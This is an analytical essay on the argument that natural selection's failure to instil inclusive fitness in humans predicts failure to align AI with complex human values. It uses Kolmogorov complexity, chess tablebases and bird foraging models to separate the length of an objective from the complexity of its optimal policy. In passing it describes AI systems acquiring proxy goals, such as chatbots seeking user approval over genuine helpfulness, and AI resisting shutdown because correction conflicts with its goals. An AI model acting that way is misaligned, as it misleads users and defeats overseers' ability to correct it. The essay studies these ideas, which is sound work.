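# A Short Fitness Objective and the Complexity of the Behavior That Maximizes It

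## The argument from natural selection's failure to instill a simple objective

Evolutionary biologists use inclusive fitness to measure how well an organism passes on its genes, counting both its own offspring and the offspring it helps its relatives to have. Natural selection favored fitness for the whole history of the human lineage, yet humans care about food, friendship, sex and music, and hardly at all about spreading their genes. This fact is used in an argument about AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. People who work on alignment argue that if selection failed to instill so simple a goal in humans, there is little chance of instilling human values, which are far more complicated, in an AI. The strength of this argument depends on whether "simple" describes the statement of a goal or the behavior that achieves it.

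### Objective, policy and acquired goal

A courier company scores a new driver by one number, the average minutes per delivery. That number is the *objective*, the quantity used to score outcomes. The driver's *policy* is the rule that says what to do in every situation the driver could face, such as which way to turn when a bridge is shut and the next customer is out until four. The *environment* is everything outside the driver that determines what those actions lead to, including the streets, the weather, the customers, and the other drivers, who may crowd onto any shortcut that becomes known. The best policy takes longer to describe than the one-line objective, and the best policy for one city would work poorly in another.

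Suppose the ring road is nearly always the fastest way across town during the driver's first months, and the driver comes to like taking it. The ring road is then a *proxy*, something an agent pursues that correlated with the objective during training. The goal the driver actually pursues is the *acquired goal*. A driver who wants to save time and a driver who wants to be on the ring road have the same delivery times while the road is clear, but their times differ once the roadworks start.

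In machine learning, the objective is often a loss function, a formula that scores how far a system's outputs are from the desired ones. Developers choose the loss function and then tune the system's parameters to minimize it (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The usual method is gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The argument from evolution treats natural selection as a similar process, in which selection corresponds to gradient descent, fitness to the loss function, and a human being to the trained system.

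### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964. It explains, among other things, how selection can favor an animal that gives up some of its own reproduction to help another. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe it as the change that an animal's behavior makes to its own number of offspring, plus the changes it makes to the numbers of offspring that others leave, each weighted by that individual's genetic relatedness to the animal, written *r*. Hamilton's weights are one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a cousin, and zero for neighbors whose kinship is negligible.

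For a single act, the calculation gives Hamilton's rule. If the act costs the actor *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* extra offspring, its effect on inclusive fitness is −*c* + *br*, and selection favors the act when *br* is greater than *c*. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more. Here *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and *r* = 1/2. The weighted benefit is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favors the act. The weighted benefit is only 0.75 if the recipient is a half-sister and 0.375 if she is a cousin, so selection opposes the act in both cases. The rule doesn't specify the values of *b* and *c*, which depend on the environment.

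Biologists still argue over one clause of the definition. Hamilton removed from an individual's score whatever it gains or loses through its own particular social surroundings, so that each offspring counts only once. If an animal helps at a relative's nest and later receives help at its own, the credit for the later help goes to the helpers who gave it. Fromhage and colleagues have proposed a rival quantity, "folk inclusive fitness", that adds back the effects an individual receives from its social partners. Wild and West answer that the proposal rests on a misreading, because Hamilton removed only what is peculiar to one individual's surroundings and left the population's average social effects in place. *The inclusive fitness controversy* separates Hamilton's rule, a statistical result about a population, from inclusive fitness, a causal property of an individual organism. Despite these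 complications, a biologist can still write down the definition in a couple of sentences.

### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Inclusive fitness is a simple objective.
2. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans hard for inclusive fitness.
3. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness as such.
4. Human values are more complex than inclusive fitness.
5. A more complex target is harder to instill in an agent than a simpler one.

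The conclusion is that developers who train an AI to hold human values should expect to fail. "Instilling" a target here means producing an agent that pursues it in both new and familiar situations. The first three premises describe a failure at an easy task, and according to the last two, AI developers face a harder one.

This list combines premises that come mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), and they wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) together. The plainest statement of the fourth and fifth premises is a parenthetical remark in Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He writes that human values are "much more complex and fragile" than inclusive genetic fitness, "and thus much trickier to transmit". The fifth premise is the inference he marks with "thus",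 which he does not defend there. He presents the remark as an addition to the post's main point, which is to distinguish a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that humans are not literally optimizing for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The strong claim is that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness would not be particularly good.

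The third premise needs the words "as such", because many of the things people want do tend to produce descendants. An essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences describes agents whose actual goal is fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food. A woman past menopause would look after her grandchildren until illness made her a net drain on the family, and would then kill herself. Soares makes the same point with a hypothetical offer, which a fitness maximizer would immediately accept, to kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that promotes your particular genes as effectively as those atoms allow.

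Yudkowsky and Soares add evidence in *A lot of people want kids*, a page of their book's online supplement. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and did not try to. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery, without changing the child's personality. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome it. If so, those parents love the child and care little about the child's genome.

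Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, denies the third premise in the sense that matters for the analogy. He argues that there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of a typical great ape species' genes, so selection succeeded by its own measure. His critic in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) replies that selection built people by promoting genes that became more common than their rivals, and that most people knowingly pass up obvious chances to promote their own genes in this way. What follows assumes, for the sake of argument, that the critic is right and the third premise is true.

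### Items 16 and 24 of *AGI Ruin*

*AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons why Yudkowsky expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to be lethal. In item 16, one of several that mention fitness, he argues that a developer who optimizes a system on a loss function computed from some simple concept should not expect the system to pursue exactly that concept. Natural selection optimized humans on a "very exact, very simple" loss function, fitness, but humans do not explicitly pursue it. He calls this the only known case, and says there are theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. A real search process has limited resources and stops at the first solutions that score well, and he holds that those solutions will not contain the loss function as their goal.

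This conclusion is narrower than the one the five premises are meant to support. In item 16, Yudkowsky claims that optimizing on a simple loss does not guarantee a matching acquired goal, and a single counterexample is enough to show that. The claim does not depend on whether human values are more complex than fitness. If Yudkowsky is right, a developer who wanted an AI to care about something as plain as the number of paperclips in existence would face the same obstacle. Fitness needs to be simple here only in the sense of having a short and exact definition. An engineer whose trained system goes wrong can often blame a vague or mistaken loss function, but that explanation is not available for humans because fitness is exact.

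Item 22 of *AGI Ruin* comes closer to comparing targets. Yudkowsky claims there that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why an outer process can find it and why it works in so many settings. He sees no such core for alignment, and in particular none that gradient descent could find more easily than natural selection could have found a desire for inclusive fitness. He is comparing how easily a search finds each target, which would support the fifth premise only if targets that are easier to find are also simpler, in whatever sense of "simple" makes the first premise true.

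In item 24, Yudkowsky treats the complexity of human values as an obstacle in its own right. He divides alignment into two approaches. One is to build an AI that wants what humanity would want on fuller reflection, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition, and to let it act without further human control. The other is to build a *corrigible* AI, which does not fully share human values but lets people correct it or shut it down. He rejects the first approach because of "the complexity of what needs to be aligned". He argues that programmers could not write it by hand, and could not teach it on the first try because it is "too weird and complicated". He does not mention fitness here. He argues against corrigibility on the separate ground that letting people shut you down conflicts with almost any goal you might have.

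So the essay covers the failure of selection in item 16 and the complexity of human values in item 24, but joining them into the full argument requires the fifth premise. The full argument also concerns a more demanding target than the essay as a whole does. Yudkowsky says near the start that he is not asking for an AI aligned to exact human values, and that he would accept one that did some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. The difficulty of instilling all of human values does not by itself show that this lower standard is out of reach.

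### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book makes its argument from evolution in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". A critic writes in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* that the comparison with natural selection is the primary argument behind the book's claim that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summarized the argument using food as an example. A taste for sugar and fat led human ancestors to eat well. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became large.

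In the supplement's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the "single, unified objective" of passing on genes with humans' contradictory urges, which is close to the fourth premise. But they explain the outcome by what was easier for selection to produce, which has little to do with the length of the objective. Squirrels hide nuts by instinct. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need a brain able to connect winter, eating and mating, and an instinct was easier to produce. If that is right, selection could not have given squirrels the goal of fitness, even though fitness has a short definition, and a reader could fairly ask whether that goal was ever easy to instill.

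Their example from AI does not involve complexity either. A chatbot's training data may fit "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the user say it was helpful" equally well, and they believe current systems have learned the second. The data would fail to distinguish the two goals even if both had equally short descriptions.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the comparison with human values when they discuss people who want children. They expect that an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent something that does to kindness what birth control does to reproduction. This argument relies on the similarity between the two failures, so it would work even if kindness and fitness were equally complex.

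### Two things that "simple" can describe

The first and fifth premises both depend on a notion of simplicity, and the argument is valid only if they use the same one. The evidence for the first premise is that inclusive fitness has a short definition, which Yudkowsky calls very simple. The fifth premise is about what a process has to build into an agent, and that may require a different notion of simplicity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, and that it looks like a very hard concept to align a mind to because the signals that would reward it are so sparse.

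In his essay *Fake Optimization Criteria*, Yudkowsky calls inclusive fitness "a single monotone optimization criterion" and compares it to one pure note, against the orchestra of human motives. He then recalls the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who thought that selection among groups for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding, leaving enough food for everyone. When this kind of selection was tried in the laboratory, it produced cannibalism. The criterion was about as short as a criterion can be, but a professional was still badly wrong about its consequences.

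The line that defines the courier's score is easy to distinguish from the knowledge of the city needed to score well. Fitness and the behavior that achieves it are easier to confuse, because biologists say both that selection favors fitness and that it favors particular behavior. Does "simple" describe the sentence that states inclusive fitness or the behavior that achieves it? And which matters for the premise that a more complex target is harder to instill?

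## Description length and computing time of an optimal policy

Computer scientists measure the simplicity of an object, such as an objective, an environment or a policy, by its *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. Description length is also called Kolmogorov complexity, written K. A string of a million ones has a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern, so the shortest program has to contain the whole record and is about a million bits long. Switching from one programming language to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every object, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other.

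*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that no method can calculate K for every object. However, the length of any program that prints an object is an upper limit on that object's K. The argument below relies on this fact.

Each sense of "simple" now has a measure. The *statement length* of an objective is its description length without the environment. *Policy complexity* is the description length of the simplest policy that gets the highest possible score. The policy program can either print a full list of actions for every situation or give the action for one situation at a time. A few extra instructions turn either program into the other, so the choice hardly affects K, but it matters a good deal when we also count computing time.

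### A program that tries every policy

The two measures are connected, because anyone who can describe the environment and the objective can also describe a best policy, at least indirectly. The following program does it:

1. It contains the shortest simulator of the environment, which works out what would happen under any given policy. This part has length K(environment).
2. It contains the shortest scoring program for the objective, which turns an outcome into a number. This part has length K(objective).
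3. It runs a loop that generates every possible policy in a fixed order, simulates each one, scores the outcome and keeps the best policy so far. The loop is the same for every environment and every objective, so its length is a constant.
4. When no policies remain, it prints the one it has kept.

The printed policy is optimal, and the simplest optimal policy cannot have a longer description than this one. Therefore

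K(best policy) ≤ K(environment) + K(objective) + constant.

The argument requires a finite number of policies and an environment that a computer can simulate. The number of policies is finite if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the number of steps is limited. If outcomes depend on chance, the program can average the score over them.

Hernández-Orallo (2013) gives two versions of this bound in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*. He wanted to measure how difficult a task is for an agent, whether human, animal or machine. His description of the environment covers everything except the agent under test: the possible states, the rules for moving between them, what each agent observes, the reward function, and the policies of all the other agents. K(environment) therefore already includes the objective. By Proposition 1, the simplest sequence of actions that earns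 the maximum reward over *t* steps has a description length of at most K(environment) + K(*t*), plus a constant. The K(*t*) term is there because the program needs to know when to stop, and it is small, since a number around a million takes only about 20 bits to write. Proposition 2 gives the same limit for the simplest policy that earns the maximum reward. He proves both with a program that tries every candidate and keeps the best, and he calls the limit on policies "very loose".

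The argument works even without an agent. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, applied it to the choice of the best element from any finite set, such as a set of shapes, networks or strings. His program lists the whole set, sorts it by score and prints the element at rank *r*. If *n* is the size of the problem, then

K(element at rank *r*, given *n*) ≤ K(set, given *n*) + K(objective) + K(*r*, given *n*) + constant.

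The best element has rank 1, which takes almost no bits to state, so only the set and the objective contribute.

Dingle's example is the set of all strings of *n* bits, scored by the number of ones. Given *n*, a short program of fixed size lists the set, and another counts the ones in a string. The best string must therefore have a short description, which we can work out before knowing that it is the string of *n* ones. For *n* = 1,000, there are 2^1000 strings, and a typical one takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but the string of ones takes only a few instructions. The worst string, all zeros, is just as simple, because its rank of 2^*n* is also easy to state.

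Something with a short description can still look complex, and Dingle allows that an optimum could look random. The digits of pi, for example, look random, but a short program can print them. An animal's intricate behavior alone therefore doesn't show that the behavior has a long description.

### Where the length of a policy comes from

By the bound, a short objective has a long optimal policy only if the environment takes many bits to describe. For example, if an agent's optimal policy takes a billion bits to describe and its objective takes a thousand, the environment must take nearly a billion. The definition of inclusive fitness fills a couple of sentences, so if the policy that maximizes it is very long, almost all of that length comes from the food, weather, predators and rivals an animal has to deal with.

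If an agent already has a full description of its environment, the simulator in the same program adds nothing to the description length. Describing the best policy then takes only K(objective), the bits needed to specify the stopping time, and a constant. For example, a courier who knew everything about the city and had unlimited time to think would need only the one-line score to work out the best route for every delivery.

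The division between objective and environment is partly a matter of choice. Hernández-Orallo counts the reward function as part of the environment. In an example from Dingle, an employer has *n* people, *n* jobs and a table of how well each person suits each job, and wants the assignment with the highest total. With 100 people the table holds 10,000 numbers, which Dingle counts as part of the objective. The objective could instead be "maximize the total", with the table as part of the environment. The combined length of objective and environment would hardly change, but the objective's statement length would fall from thousands of numbers to one line. Hamilton's rule is similarly short because it leaves the benefit and cost of each act to the environment.

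An environment with a long description can have an optimal policy with a short one. Hernández-Orallo describes an environment that gives the agent a patternless stream of observations and rewards a simple response, such as repeating each observation. If the stream is a million random bits, the environment takes about a million bits to describe, and so does the sequence of actions that earns the full reward. But the best policy is to copy each observation, which takes only a few instructions to describe, far less than the upper bound allows.

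Short objectives in the same environment can also differ in the complexity of their best policies. If the courier company scored its drivers on how little fuel they burned, the objective would be no longer than before, but the best policy would be to stay parked, which requires no knowledge of the streets. Making an objective longer can even shorten the policy. If the company kept its original score but added a clause giving a perfect result to any driver who never leaves the depot, the best policy would simply be to stay there. So the length of an objective does not determine the complexity of its best policy, even when the environment is fixed.

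### Charging for computing time

K does not account for how long a program runs. Goldberg and colleagues argue that K alone is therefore not an adequate foundation for studying learning by real computers. For example, the program that tries every policy is short, but it can take far too long to run. An agent that makes 100 yes-or-no choices in a row has 2^100 possible sequences of actions, or about 10^30. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

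The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a measure that charges for both length and time. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reissue of a 1984 paper, defines it as the smallest possible value of a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time:

Kt(*x*) = the minimum, over programs *p* that print *x*, of length(*p*) + log time(*p*).

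With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to Kt. This weighting suits a search for a program, because one more bit of length doubles the number of candidates and a doubling of the running time doubles the work of testing each one, so either doubles the total work. Levin showed that searching candidates in order of Kt instead of length is as fast as any other method up to a constant factor. Such a search finds *x* in roughly 2^Kt(*x*) steps, as *The program is still there* (2026) notes.

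Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If an agent can meet *n* situations, with two options in each, there are 2^*n* policies, so the logarithm of the time needed to try them all is at least *n*. A plain list of the right option for each situation is also *n* bits long, so under Kt, trying every policy guarantees nothing better than listing the optimal one. The bound on Kt therefore includes a term that grows with the number of situations, whereas the corresponding term in the bound on K is constant. Hernández-Orallo accordingly warns that his limit on action sequences would fail if Kt replaced K.

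Better methods shrink the extra term. In a game with a finite list of positions, a program can work backwards from the final positions in time roughly proportional to the number of positions, *n*. This reduces the extra term from about *n* bits to about log *n* bits. However, Kt can be small even for a calculation that no computer will ever complete, because 2^150 steps add only 150 bits.

The *logical depth* of an object, as defined by the physicist Charles Bennett, is the time that its shortest program, or one only slightly longer, takes to print it. A string of ones is shallow because a simple loop prints it almost at once. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program copies out the record. A deep object has a short description, but every program close to the shortest takes a very long time to print it. The bound on K puts no useful limit on depth, so an optimal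 policy can have a short description that no agent could use in time to act.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built decision problems around 3-SAT, the task of determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A simple circuit, with a fixed number of layers and a modest number of components, can represent both the rules of the environment and the reward. Representing the optimal policy, however, is NP-complete, so a fast way to compute it would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Feng and Zhong also built a second class of problems in which equally simple circuits represent both the environment and the optimal policy. A simple environment therefore sometimes, but not always, has an optimal policy that is hard to compute. Competitors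 can add to the difficulty, since even finding a strategy that no rare alternative could displace may be computationally hard.

### Chess

Programmers have measured how much space perfect play in chess takes up. The rules, including what counts as a win, fit into a few kilobytes of code. The environment also includes the opponent, but an opponent who always makes the best reply adds only about a line to the description. A short program could therefore choose a perfect move in any position by following every sequence of moves to the end of the game. If the goal were instead to beat one particular human as quickly as possible, the description of the environment would have to include that person's habits.

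Hernández-Orallo uses chess to illustrate the effect of computing time. Finding the quickest win is computationally hard even for someone who knows the rules and the opponent's moves, though with infinite time they could find the best play.

For positions with few pieces, programmers have computed the outcome under perfect play in advance and stored it in *endgame tablebases*. A player can look up the position after each legal move and avoid any move that throws away a win or a draw. Programmers usually build a tablebase by working backwards from the end of the game. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues report in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that the largest complete sets cover positions with seven pieces or fewer, counting both kings. In Syzygy, the most widely used format, the complete set is 17 tebibytes, or about 19 trillion bytes.

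Tables for eight pieces are far larger, and a game of chess starts with 32. In a January 2026 forum post, quoted by syzygy in the thread *Tablebase suggestion*, Kirill Kryukov gave a count of 87,076,702,767,652 legal positions for the largest eight-piece ending, in which a king, rook, bishop, knight and pawn face a king, bishop and knight. In another thread on the same forum, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a programmer estimates that the largest compressed files for eight pieces will probably be around 5 terabytes each.

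The file of results for an ending of this size may take up several terabytes, but its K is low because the rules and a program that works backwards from checkmate are enough to regenerate it. Kt, which also counts the logarithm of the program's running time, is only slightly higher. If the program visits each of the 87 trillion positions once, that logarithm is about 46 bits, and a thousand steps of work per position would add only another 10. The file is large because it stores the answers in advance, and a player who is willing to calculate needs to store less.

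Gomboc and colleagues measured this exchange directly for endings with three to five pieces. They compared several ways of storing the outcomes and timed how long each took to look up a position:

| Storage method | Space on disk | Average time per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed file | 113,121 MiB | 1.2 milliseconds |
| Syzygy | 378 MiB | 15.9 milliseconds |

Syzygy needs about 300 times less space and 13 times more time. Part of the space saving comes from a small search through possible captures during lookup, so the file doesn't always have to store the true outcome. This kind of search is a way to represent a policy in compressed form.

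No one knows of a short, fast program that plays the full game of chess perfectly, but no one has proved that such a program can't exist, so the claim that perfect chess is deep remains a well-supported guess.

### Simple dynamics with a finely divided policy

The size of a policy also depends on how it is represented. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered a common form of neural network that computes piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. A network needs more units to produce more segments. For example, a network with a single input and one layer of *d* hidden units can produce at most *d* + 1 segments.

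The environment's state is a single number *s* between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. Action 0 doubles *s* and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 does the same but also adds 2^−*H*, where *H* is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever *s* is at least one-half, and a small penalty whenever it takes action 1. The graph of the next state against *s* has at most three straight segments for either action.

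The optimal policy chooses action 1 exactly when binary digit *H* + 1 of the current state is 0. Doubling *s* shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on whether the first digit is 1. Take *H* = 4 and a state that begins 0.01100. Action 0 leads to a state that begins 0.1100. Action 1 adds 0.0001 to that and gives 0.1101. The added 1 reaches the first place three steps later and earns a reward. If the fifth digit of the original state were already 1, adding 0.0001 would be a mistake.

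As *s* goes from 0 to 1, that digit passes through 2^(*H*+1) stretches of constant value, and the graph of the policy has as many pieces. That makes 32 pieces for *H* = 4 and more than two million for *H* = 20, while the dynamics never need more than three. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward also needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with *H*. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot earn that much reward unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in *H*.

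The theorem is consistent with the bound on K because the optimal policy has a one-line formula. A general-purpose program can read digit *H* + 1 directly, but a shallow network has to represent every switch separately. The guarantee that changing languages adds only a constant to description length applies to languages that can express any program, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do. Dong and colleagues point out that a network with about *H* layers could represent the long-run value of each action in this environment, but they found this type of network hard to train on a toy problem.

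Planning ahead also avoids the problem. An agent can use a model of the dynamics to check every sequence of actions for the next *k* steps, then consult a stored estimate of the resulting state's value. Dong and colleagues proved that such an agent can earn the maximum reward with a stored function of only 2^(*H*−*k*+1) pieces. For *H* = 20, looking ahead 10 steps cuts the stored function from about two million pieces to 2,048. However, the agent needs more computing time, since a simple planner has to check 1,024 sequences of actions at every move.

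A theorem about one constructed environment does not show how common the gap is. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with at most four pieces in their dynamics, and 8.6% of them had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they generated the dynamics to favor larger fluctuations, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. They then trained a standard learning algorithm on one environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs, the algorithm did not get close to the best reward, but it did when they added a planner that looked three steps ahead.

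By contrast, in more realistic simulated robotics tasks, including one where a hand turns a cube, they found no case where the values of the best actions were too complicated for a large enough network. The gap is not confined to a single contrived example, but there is little evidence that it is severe in the kind of physical task an animal faces.

### Policies that are nearly as good

Policy complexity, as defined above, counts only policies that reach the highest score, which can make a task look harder than it is. Hernández-Orallo points out that the second-best policy may score almost as well and have a much shorter description. He illustrates this with a plot of hypothetical values in which the best policy has complexity 30, but policies with complexity 14 do almost as well. If these values were bits, a search that tried programs in order of length would have to try about 2^16, or 65,536,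 times as many candidates to reach the best policy as to reach the shorter one.

The shortest near-optimal policy is never longer than the shortest optimal one, because every optimal policy is also near-optimal. How much shorter it is depends on the task. Strong chess programs fit on a phone and beat every human player without storing anything close to a complete table of perfect moves. But in the environment of Dong and colleagues, a network that falls 8% short of the optimal reward still needs exponentially many pieces.

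A designer can penalize complexity explicitly. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, have a planner maximize total reward minus β times the description length of its sequence of actions. If β is positive but very small, the planner picks the simplest of the optimal plans, and a larger β leads it to give up some reward for a simpler plan. The usual method of planning backwards step by step does not work for this combined score, because a pattern can run through the whole sequence, so the description length is not a sum of separate terms for each step. Stefansson and Johansson therefore used other search methods, with an estimate of K, and found simple routes for a mobile robot.

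Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward an agent loses by using a simpler policy in two small grid worlds, where it has to reach a goal without falling into a hole or off a cliff. They penalized policies for complexity at many penalty strengths and averaged the results over 50 runs. Simpler policies earned less reward in both worlds. When Wu and Sims changed the layout of the hazards, agents under a stronger penalty lost less reward at first but ended up with a lower reward after more practice.

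Wu and Sims measure a different kind of complexity from K: the mutual information between an agent's current state and its actions, or how strongly the actions depend on the state. The policy of copying each observation scores as high as possible on this measure, since every action depends entirely on what the agent sees, yet its program is only a few instructions long. Their experiments show that ignoring the surroundings reduces reward, but not that a policy which responds closely to its surroundings must have a long description.

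The table below gives the quantities for Dingle's bit-counting problem, chess and inclusive fitness. In the first column, the "policy" is the winning string. Nobody has measured the fitness entries in bits, so that column relies on the bound and on what is known about the definition.

| Quantity | Counting ones in *n* bits | Chess | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement length of the objective | A few instructions | A few instructions | A couple of sentences |
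| Description length of the environment | The number *n* | A few kilobytes, with a perfect opponent | Unknown, presumably very large |
| Policy complexity, ignoring time | A few instructions, given *n* | Little more than the rules | Unknown, at most about the environment plus the definition |
| Time to compute the best policy | About *n* steps | Out of reach for the full game by any known method | Unknown |
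| Space to store the answers in full | *n* bits | 17 TiB for seven pieces or fewer | Unknown |
| Simplest near-optimal policy | About as short as the best | Small enough for a phone, if very strong play counts | Unknown, possibly much shorter than the best |

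## How an organism's state and a changing environment alter the fittest behavior

The number of descendants an act produces depends on the animal's circumstances. Even for an animal that lives alone, these include the condition of its body and how its surroundings change from day to day and year to year. An act that maximizes one animal's fitness can therefore kill another of the same species an hour later.

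### A bird with two feeding periods left

Suppose a small bird needs 4 units of energy reserves at dusk to survive a winter night. It has two feeding periods left, and in each it can visit one of two patches. The safe patch always gives 1 unit. The risky patch gives 3 units with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.9 units.

*Dynamic programming* finds the best choice by working backwards from the end. With one period left, a bird with 3 units should feed safely, because it is certain to gain the one unit it needs. A bird with 1 or 2 units would still have fewer than 4 after feeding safely and would die in the night, so it should choose the risky patch, where it survives with probability 0.3. A bird with no reserves can't reach 4 whichever it chooses.

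These results give the value of each choice in the period before. A bird with 2 units can feed safely twice and is certain to survive. If a bird with 1 unit feeds safely, it reaches 2 and then has a 0.3 chance of surviving in the last period. If it gambles instead, it has a 0.3 chance of reaching 4, and if it fails, it can gamble again. Its probability of survival is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so it should gamble, although the risky patch yields less food on average.

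| Reserves | Best patch, one period left | Chance of survival | Best patch, two periods left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0 | Either | 0.3 |
| 1 | Risky | 0.3 | Risky | 0.51 |
| 2 | Risky | 0.3 | Safe | 1 |
| 3 | Safe | 1 | Either | 1 |
| 4 or more | Either | 1 | Either | 1 |

The best behavior depends on the time left and the weather, even though the objective stays the same. A bird with 2 units should feed safely if it has two periods left and gamble if it has one. On a milder night, when 3 units were enough, a bird with 1 unit and two periods left could be sure of surviving by feeding safely twice.

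The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara promoted this method for studying animal behavior in 1986, as did Marc Mangel and Colin Clark. Their models are *state-dependent*, meaning that the best act can depend on the animal's reserves or other aspects of its condition. *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter* applies the method to a bird of 10 to 13 grams. Every five minutes, the bird chooses among six behaviors, including two ways of foraging and several ways of saving energy by lowering its body temperature. The model leaves out stored food, which some species also have to manage. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a model with 100 levels of fat would need a table of 28,800 entries, one for each combination of period and fat level. Adding 100 levels of stored food would bring that to 2.88 million.

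As in chess, the size of such a table doesn't reliably indicate how complex the policy is. One rule generates the whole table for the bird above. The bird feeds safely if safe feeding alone can reach 4 units by dusk, and otherwise gambles. Biologists call a more general version the *energy budget rule*. An animal should prefer a constant source of food if it can expect to meet its energy needs, and a variable source with the same average if it can't.

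### Tests on juncos

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested this prediction on four captive songbirds. Under his laboratory conditions, a junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate about 163 in the first 90 minutes, leaving 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco then withheld food before feeding the bird at a fixed rate. After one hour without food, a bird on 120 seeds an hour could expect 900 more seeds before dark, well above the 602 it needed. After four hours without food, a bird on 60 seeds an hour could expect only 270.

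In each test, the bird chose 25 times between two feeding stations. For example, one might always offer 3 seeds, while the other offered 1 or 5 with equal probability. Both stations always offered the same average number of seeds. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of the same station as a preference.

| Food the bird could expect | Tests | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No preference |
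|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than it needed | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| About what it needed | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Less than it needed | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The results fit the prediction well, but as Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories*, the design had a flaw. Caraco kept the feeding rate steady by making the birds wait longer after a large reward, so the variable station varied in delay as well as amount. Caraco and colleagues later avoided this problem by changing the temperature instead. They gave yellow-eyed juncos a choice between always getting four seeds and an even chance of one or seven. The birds preferred the gamble at 1°C and the constant four at 19°C.

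The evidence from other species is weaker. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 24 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets. When the amount of food varied, preferences shifted at least partly in the predicted direction in 14 studies, but switched completely in only eight. They suspect the true number of failures is higher, because null results are harder to publish. Support for the rule has weakened as studies have accumulated, and most now fail to show the predicted shift.

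Some failures may come from testing animals in the wrong condition. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes Lim and colleagues' revision of the theory, under which animals with very low or very high energy budgets should be indifferent to risk. Likewise, in the table for the small bird, a bird with 4 units survives whatever it does, and a bird with none and one period left dies whatever it does, so neither has a reason to prefer one patch.

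Other failures may come from how animals perceive quantities. Animals tend to avoid variation in the amount of food but seek variation in the delay before it arrives, often regardless of their reserves. Kacelnik and Bateson trace this to Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference an animal can detect grows in proportion to the quantity. Animals remember large quantities less precisely than small ones, so most memories of a variable source fall below its true average. This makes variable amounts less attractive and variable delays more attractive. If this is right, some apparent responses to risk are side effects of how animals remember quantities.

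These results are evidence about how closely animals approach the best policy. The calculation that a hungry bird should sometimes gamble holds whether or not juncos gamble.

### Wet years and dry years

In the example, each bird's luck at the risky patch is independent of the other birds' luck, so good and bad luck even out across a large population. The calculation changes when a whole generation lives through the same weather.

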